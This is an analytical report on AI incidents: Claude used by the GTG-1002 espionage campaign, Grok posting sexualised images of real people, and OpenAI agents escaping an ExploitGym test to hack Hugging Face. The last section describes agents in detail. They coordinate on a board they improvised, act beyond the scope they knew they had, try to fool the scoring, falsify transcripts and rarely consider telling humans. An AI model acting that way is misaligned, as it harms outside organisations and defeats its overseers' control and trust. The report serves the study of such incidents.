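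The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that, for each target, Claude completes 85 steps that would each take a skilled person an hour, and people complete another 15, mostly approvals, that take 20 minutes each. Suppose also that people spend 300 hours building the framework before the first attack.

| What is counted | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 85 | 15 | 85% |
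| Hours of human work done or replaced | 85 | 5 | 94% |
| The same hours, with the framework spread over 30 targets | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| The same hours, with the framework used on one target | 85 | 305 | 22% |

All four figures describe the same work by Claude. None is adjusted for difficulty, so an hour of routine searching counts as much as an hour of designing the framework. Results that Claude made up also count in full. A small share of the work can still be essential, since the attack in this example would stop without the approvals.

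Counting requests exaggerates the model's share even more, because computers make many small requests where a person would make one decision. Ordinary scanning software has made requests in this way for decades. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done.

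Anthropic also had to correct its public summary, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second", which is slower by a factor of hundreds or more. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person working by hand, which supports the argument that software was doing the work, but a scanner could also send requests at that rate.

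Klein's estimate that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude is more useful than the percentage, because it indicates how much labor the hackers saved. However, Anthropic has not said how many people the group actually used.

### Missing indicators and a private answer

Security researchers objected most to the information missing from Anthropic's report. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that reports on intrusions usually include "indicators of compromise", traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing products already detected the methods it described. According to The Stack, a specialist who writes as djnn complained that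 readers could verify very little of it.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint, since some defenders could use the information, but it does not help organisations outside those agreements or researchers who want to check the claim about autonomy.

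Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun had an interest of his own. Semafor pointed out that admitting bad news can make a company look transparent, though vague admissions can also make customers sceptical. Anthropic stood to gain from a story about how capable its model was, but it also reported that the model had made things up and had helped to steal data, and it would be odd for a company to invent those details to promote its product.

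TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that uses an AI agent on its own systems needs it to be right nearly every time, whereas a spy can try 30 organisations and be satisfied with four. Most of the campaign's attempts apparently failed, which fits an unreliable tool used on a large scale.

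Anthropic's case against China is partly circumstantial. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that the Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not reveal. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

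Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. This is possible, but convenience seems a simpler explanation, since Claude may have been the best tool available. Other apparent state hackers later took the same risk.

No government or victim appears to have publicly confirmed the account. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated its main points in a letter inviting Anthropic to testify, but attributed them to the company's report. The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation only "partially autonomous". At the hearing on 17 December, the witness on the campaign was Logan Graham of Anthropic.

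The AI Incident Database groups 34 reports under this incident, including The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Articles that repeat one company's findings do not confirm them, however many there are. Atherton's list of new incidents dates the case to 13 November, the day of the disclosure, so anyone who sorts the records by date will place the attack two months late.

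### From data extortion to JADEPUFFER

Criminals had already moved from asking chatbots for advice to letting them act. Klein said that in March 2025 hackers were mostly copying text and code out of chatbot conversations. By August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation run with Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, which locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for its return. People directed the extortion operation throughout. GTG-1002's campaign was larger and its operators intervened less often, so it went further than the extortion operation but was not a completely new kind of attack.

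The method appears to have spread the next year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it includes indicators of compromise. One group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and stole students' personal data from an education company.

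A single French-speaking activist tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and published a tool that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. This is probably the clearest example of what one person can now do, and the harm fell on individuals rather than institutions.

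Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised Anthropic's report as saying that people often oversaw operations rather than carrying them out themselves. But autonomy varied widely. Some hackers used Claude as a programming assistant, while others ran groups of agents for days with little supervision. People still chose most of the targets and decided how to profit from the results. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. The share of work done by AI is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attack did.

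According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026), the security company Sysdig published an analysis on 1 July 2026 of an intrusion by JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operator. Sysdig assessed the intrusion as the first documented ransomware operation in which an AI agent carried out every stage. The agent reached a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and destroyed the originals.

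CybelAngel's *JADEPUFFER* says that no human issued a command. But Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel thinks a person still directed the model and was not very skilled. The attacker kept no decryption keys and gave no payment address, so the victim could not have paid to recover the data. The two accounts may be compatible if a person set the goal and the agent did the rest.

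The operation was, by most descriptions, more autonomous than GTG-1002, but it was much less competent. In a later assessment, ZeroFox, another security company, said that such agents were still unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that did not work, and that it had not yet seen ready-made kits for these attacks on sale. An unskilled attacker with an agent can evidently destroy data, but making money from the attack seems to require more skill. In all these cases a person wanted the intrusion, whereas nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face that same July.

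### What a developer can see in its logs

A developer has evidence that few other investigators can get. Its logs record what a hacker asked for, what the model did and how long each step took, sometimes before an attack reaches its victim. Without those logs, nobody could have described how GTG-1002 divided the work between people and Claude. However, they contain much less about what happened to stolen data afterwards, and nothing about attacks that used another company's model. Anthropic says its findings "likely" reflect how hackers use other advanced models too, which is a reasonable guess but goes beyond what it can observe.

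Most of the misuse that other companies reported in 2025 was less dramatic. In October, OpenAI said hackers had used its models to build basic malware of low to medium quality, according to The Stack. In February it had described a China-linked operation that used AI to build a tool for monitoring social media posts in Western countries. Microsoft said criminals in China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were using AI to automate phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Microsoft had also warned that AI was making foreign adversaries' campaigns less labour-intensive, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025). In 2026 Google alleged that a group had used its Gemini model to create phishing sites for text-message scams, a case that Atherton lists.

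Readers can also check these reports against one another. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of theft that Anthropic later attributed to the Russian-linked group, so two companies with different evidence had seen the same activity. The account of GTG-1002 has had no comparable public check.

The largest published set of such cases is also Anthropic's. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, and the share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Only 54 accounts had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, as GTG-1002 did.

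GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, although it used about as many techniques as many medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group linked those techniques. But the score combines Anthropic's judgements of the hackers, the model's contribution and the impact, so it is not an independent test of the company's view of the campaign.

The rise in risk is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose accounts that they knew enough about to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Suppose 1,000 hackers misuse a model every year, and its developer catches 10% in the first year and 20% in the second. The developer's count would double from 100 to 200 even though the number of hackers stayed the same. Anthropic warns in the September report that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel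 ones.

AI developers may not be catching the most capable hackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) raises the possibility that skilled groups use rival or open models to avoid monitoring. If a group runs an open model on its own computers, no developer has logs of what it did.

Investigators then have to infer the use of AI from what the attackers leave behind. The security firm Volexity did this in October 2025 with a suspected Chinese group and published its indicators, according to The Stack. It concluded with high confidence that the group used language models, partly because the group's campaigns were fast and varied and partly because some of its decisions made no sense. Volexity acknowledged that no single clue could prove this. The method will probably work less well as models make fewer mistakes.

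## Sexual images of real people made with Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. This let outsiders count the pictures within weeks, whereas only Anthropic had the logs of what the hackers did with Claude. The totals are less certain than many reports made them look, and people disagree about how to divide the blame between the users and the company.

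### From 311,762 images to 4.4 million

Grok has its own account on X, and users can tag it in a reply to someone else's post. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a short request to show her in less clothing, and Grok would post the edited image where she and her followers could see it.

The New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that the surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

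Musk's posts probably made an existing trend larger. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women.

According to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*, X removed the media tab from Grok's profile in early January. This made the pictures harder to browse but did not stop anyone from making more. On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for premium features, and the number of images fell considerably. On 14 January, it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing.

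A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Ofcom, the British media regulator, later said that the company had also blocked images of real people in revealing clothes on the standalone service around the time Ofcom opened its investigation in January. Either that block came later than Ofcom's wording suggests or it worked badly. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on the platform.

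### How 101 pictures became 23,000

The most quoted estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to label each one. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

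The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts, which imply a total of 4.62 million images. Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 of them.

| | In the sample | Share | Multiplied by 231 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 20,000 | 100% | 4.62 million |
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3.00 million |
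| Sexualised, apparently children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,300 |

Each of the 101 pictures behind the estimate for children adds 231 to it. Another random sample could easily have contained 82 such pictures, or 122, so the estimate has a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The overall estimate of 3 million is much more precise because it is based on almost 13,000 pictures, and chance would change it by only about 1%.

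Labelling errors matter more for the larger number. Red Hot Cyber gives the model's F1 score as 95%. This score combines how often the model was right when it called an image sexualised with the share of sexualised images it found. If the model did equally well on both, its errors would cancel out and the total would hardly change. But a model that found 99.5% of the sexualised images, and was right about only 91% of those it called sexualised, would also score 95%, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. People checked every image that seemed to show a child, which removes false alarms but doesn't find images of children that the model missed.

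Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate by using one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, then checking some of the results by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which would be 1.8 million of all 4.4 million images. This is unsurprisingly lower than CCDH's estimate, since they left out men and children, covered fewer days and meant to be conservative. Their estimate is also useful support for CCDH, which Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed that suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

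Neither total is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, so the 3 million would include an image of a woman who asked to see herself in a swimsuit. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all 3 million non-consensual. Its summary is labelled as AI-generated. The best evidence on consent is a doctoral researcher's analysis of about 500 posts at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian.

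The figure for children has been distorted in a similar way. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) gives CCDH's estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate could be too high or too low, and CCDH's definition of "sexualised" is not a legal test. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a summary of Bouchaud's study, reports that 2% of images appeared to show people aged 18 or younger. Two per cent of 4.62 million is about 92,000, four times CCDH's number, but that figure includes 18-year-olds and may include images that were not sexual.

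Nobody has published a count of victims. The number of images doesn't show how many there are, because one woman may appear in a hundred of them. No estimate includes private use of the app.

### Whose act was it?

X blamed users, saying in a January statement that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X also claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026).

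The users bear some of the blame. They chose the women, and The Guardian describes them coaching one another on what to ask for. But the comparison with uploading leaves out most of what the company did. These users supplied a written request and someone else's photograph rather than a finished picture. xAI's model made the new picture, xAI's account published it, and xAI's social network distributed it.

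The company's choices also seem to have mattered a great deal. Far fewer images appeared after X restricted the feature on 8 January, and a sudden loss of interest among millions of users is probably not the reason. Some of those users may have moved to the app, where nobody could count the images they made.

Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She notes that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had already caused an outcry that year with antisemitic posts.

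This is good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence that anyone wanted the scandal. Vergnolle links to a report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Their suspicion doesn't establish that he did. On 6 January X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images, but other news could have brought people to X that week.

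The case is misuse in Atherton and McGregor's broad sense. It fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, which involves users defying the developer, because the developer's owner had just shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. It isn't misalignment, because Grok did what people asked.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital-rights group, proposed that developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when a third party bypasses them. That seems fair, especially to people who release open models, but it would not have helped xAI much, because users got these pictures with plain requests.

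### What easy access changed

People had been making fake nudes of classmates for years. In 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nudes of them from photos on social media. A youth court put 15 minors on probation the following year. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. It shut down in 2025.

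Grok posted far more images than that in a few days, though comparing the counts understates the harm from the older forum, since a picture of someone in a swimsuit is usually less damaging than a fake sex video. The bigger change was in who could take part and who would see the result. A boy using a "nudify" app had to find the app and then share the picture himself. On X he could ask Grok in the middle of an ordinary conversation, and Grok published the picture for him, often under the victim's own post. Red Hot Cyber reports that people altered students' school photos this way too.

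Publicity also brought a faster response. Regulators were writing to X within a week of Musk's posts, whereas classmates can pass a fake around for weeks before an adult hears of it. Grok was not the only source on the platform. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes posts there that advertised other undressing tools.

### Investigations and blocks

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 and 11 January, and lifted the blocks within a few weeks after the company promised safeguards.

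Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It called the case a matter of the "highest priority". Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block a site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). As of 14 October, it had finished gathering evidence on X's duties but had not decided whether X had broken the law. Before ruling that X had done so, Ofcom must issue a provisional view and let X reply.

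The inquiry has led to some changes but has not reached a verdict. Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could reach some of the pornography on X, and X fixed this. The company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, also stopped people in Britain from making or viewing pornography with the standalone Grok. Ofcom had to persuade the company to do this, because gaps in the Online Safety Act prevented the regulator from investigating images made with it. A separate investigation by Britain's data protection regulator was still open at the end of October, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

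In January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported. The Commission then opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, before the surge.

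### The laws against it

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The removal requirement took effect only in May 2026, four months too late to help the women whose images were posted on X. The law defines intimate images by nudity and sexual acts, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures.

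Some victims have sued xAI. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed her case in January over altered pictures of her. Other plaintiffs claim the company left out "industry-standard guardrails" or trained Grok on child abuse material. In December, Vergnolle still described these as claims and accusations.

The EU went further and banned the tools. Lawmakers had pressed for a ban since the Grok scandal, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The ban is part of the AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems built to make child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and people who use a system for that purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures, according to Paul, Weiss'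 *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The clause on foreseeable output seems to describe Grok in early January well. But PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* summarises the political agreement as covering a person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities", which may again exclude images of people in swimwear. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

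EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, criticises lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the ban through the wrong process. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. The British experience partly answers her, since a law about platforms can miss a chatbot that people use in private. Her worry about enforcement is harder to dismiss. On the ban's first day, researchers working for Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudify sites still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is a short test, but the sites' operators had known the date for months. Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

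## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

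Two long reports on the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, a technical account. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wrote the other with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The reports agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were looking for.

### From the restart on 7 July to the admission on 21 July

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a secret piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

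Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations after dealing with a security incident |
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet and start leaving one another messages |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
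| 11 | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's live systems before dawn and run their own commands there in the afternoon |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of the network |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
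| 21 | OpenAI publicly admits this |

Some accounts date the start of the attack to 9 July rather than 11 July. Hugging Face's later technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but puts the agents' time inside its systems at only about two and a half days. The last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, so they would have got in early on 11 July. OpenAI's report dates the first extraction of data to 4:38 that morning. The earlier actions were preparation, much of it on other companies' services.

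Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company's own AI tools had helped detect the break-in. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safeguards blocked the requests because of the real attack commands in them. The staff switched to an open model on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

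OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later it began investigating the alert in its research systems, but it had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) called this reply his favourite detail of the story.

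The public admission came in a post by OpenAI (2026) on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live site. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They obtained passwords and keys for many of the company's internal services and downloaded four private code repositories.

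They also modified one private repository and proposed a change to its code. This was probably the closest they came to affecting Hugging Face's users, but the proposal was never merged into the code the company runs.

Hugging Face said in its July statement that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and that its published software was clean when checked. It was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later timeline, which says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym.

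The agents also used a customer's account at an unnamed storage service and took control of a customer's application running on the cloud provider Modal. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

On 19 July, agents in later test runs broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

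The harm was serious for Hugging Face but narrow. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Neither its July statement nor OpenAI's report estimates the cost.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised on an internal service, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

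The main board began when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a message asking for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not lead to the flag. Within three hours, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of what followed. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

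Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI had not set up such a check.

Hundreds of agents then spent days using deception to try to pass a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others falsified the record of their own actions. Agents inserted false results into at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those studied, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

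The agents also divided the work. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. While it was active, the newer agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It persuaded some agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result.

One agent found the first way into Hugging Face's live systems early on 11 July, and hundreds joined in over the next several hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

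### Answers or the scoring system?

OpenAI reported that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) similarly described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for more than one reason per agent. They concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it.

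| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to get information about the scoring system, and for about 30 it was to get solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The labels are still better evidence than OpenAI's general description. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one.

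If agents break in to steal answers, a developer can make break-ins less likely by keeping answers off the internet. That would not help much if agents break in to learn how they will be graded.

The agents generally knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

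Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board about emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. Although the agents were using a hacked system at the time, a third vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, and none reported it. A similar search found very little reasoning about deceiving people rather than automated checks, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion from its own review. The clearest exceptions were misleading descriptions agents attached to malicious files and code changes.

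### Six days inside OpenAI

Redwood's contribution is sometimes easy to mistake for a second investigation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published a summary on Redwood's site the day after the full report came out, but it describes the same joint work and gives the same findings.

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed the models because the transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments each, were far too long for people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading.

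Wijk and colleagues say this model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious code change deceptively. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but are not confident they would have noticed. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends heavily on these searches, so it is less well supported than the counts of messages and participants.

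OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and everything after 13 July, including the attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost everything they reviewed dates from 7 July or later.

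OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that some of their editing decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted AI companies to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Elaine Herzberg's death, gets after a crash.

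That criticism seems right about the terms, but the investigation was still worth having. OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data, and the team's findings about the agents' main motive contradict OpenAI's report. None of the earlier cases involving Anthropic's or OpenAI's products had as detailed an outside check.

The reports still differ on a few points. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. They also cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that models have produced correct answers to 78%. A possible explanation is that agents reached some of those answers by unintended methods, since OpenAI did not check how they obtained the flag.

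At about 1:30 on the morning of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later, but by then the largest part of the attack was over.

### Misaligned agents and missed warnings

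The agents' behavior was misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definitions, because the agents pursued a passing score in ways that OpenAI had not intended and that the agents themselves described as out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is compatible with misalignment, which doesn't require a wish to do damage. The agents probably targeted Hugging Face only because they thought it might help them pass.

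The agents went beyond what OpenAI had told them to do. OpenAI had told them to hack and had removed the safeguards, but it had also instructed them to use only one flaw in one program and told them that other methods would fail. The agents understood this, because they worked hard to hide their use of other methods.

OpenAI's training had encouraged the behaviour. The company reviewed the training records and found that cheating had increased during the runs that produced the research model. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original obtained the original and copied it, and the training rewarded the result. Attempts to probe and exploit the training environment also increased during at least one run, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

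Other accounts put more weight on how OpenAI handled the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security consultancy IANS, pointed to significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

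OpenAI's own chronology supports them:

- On 12 May an agent in training left a message asking other agents for a file it could not reach.
- Around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
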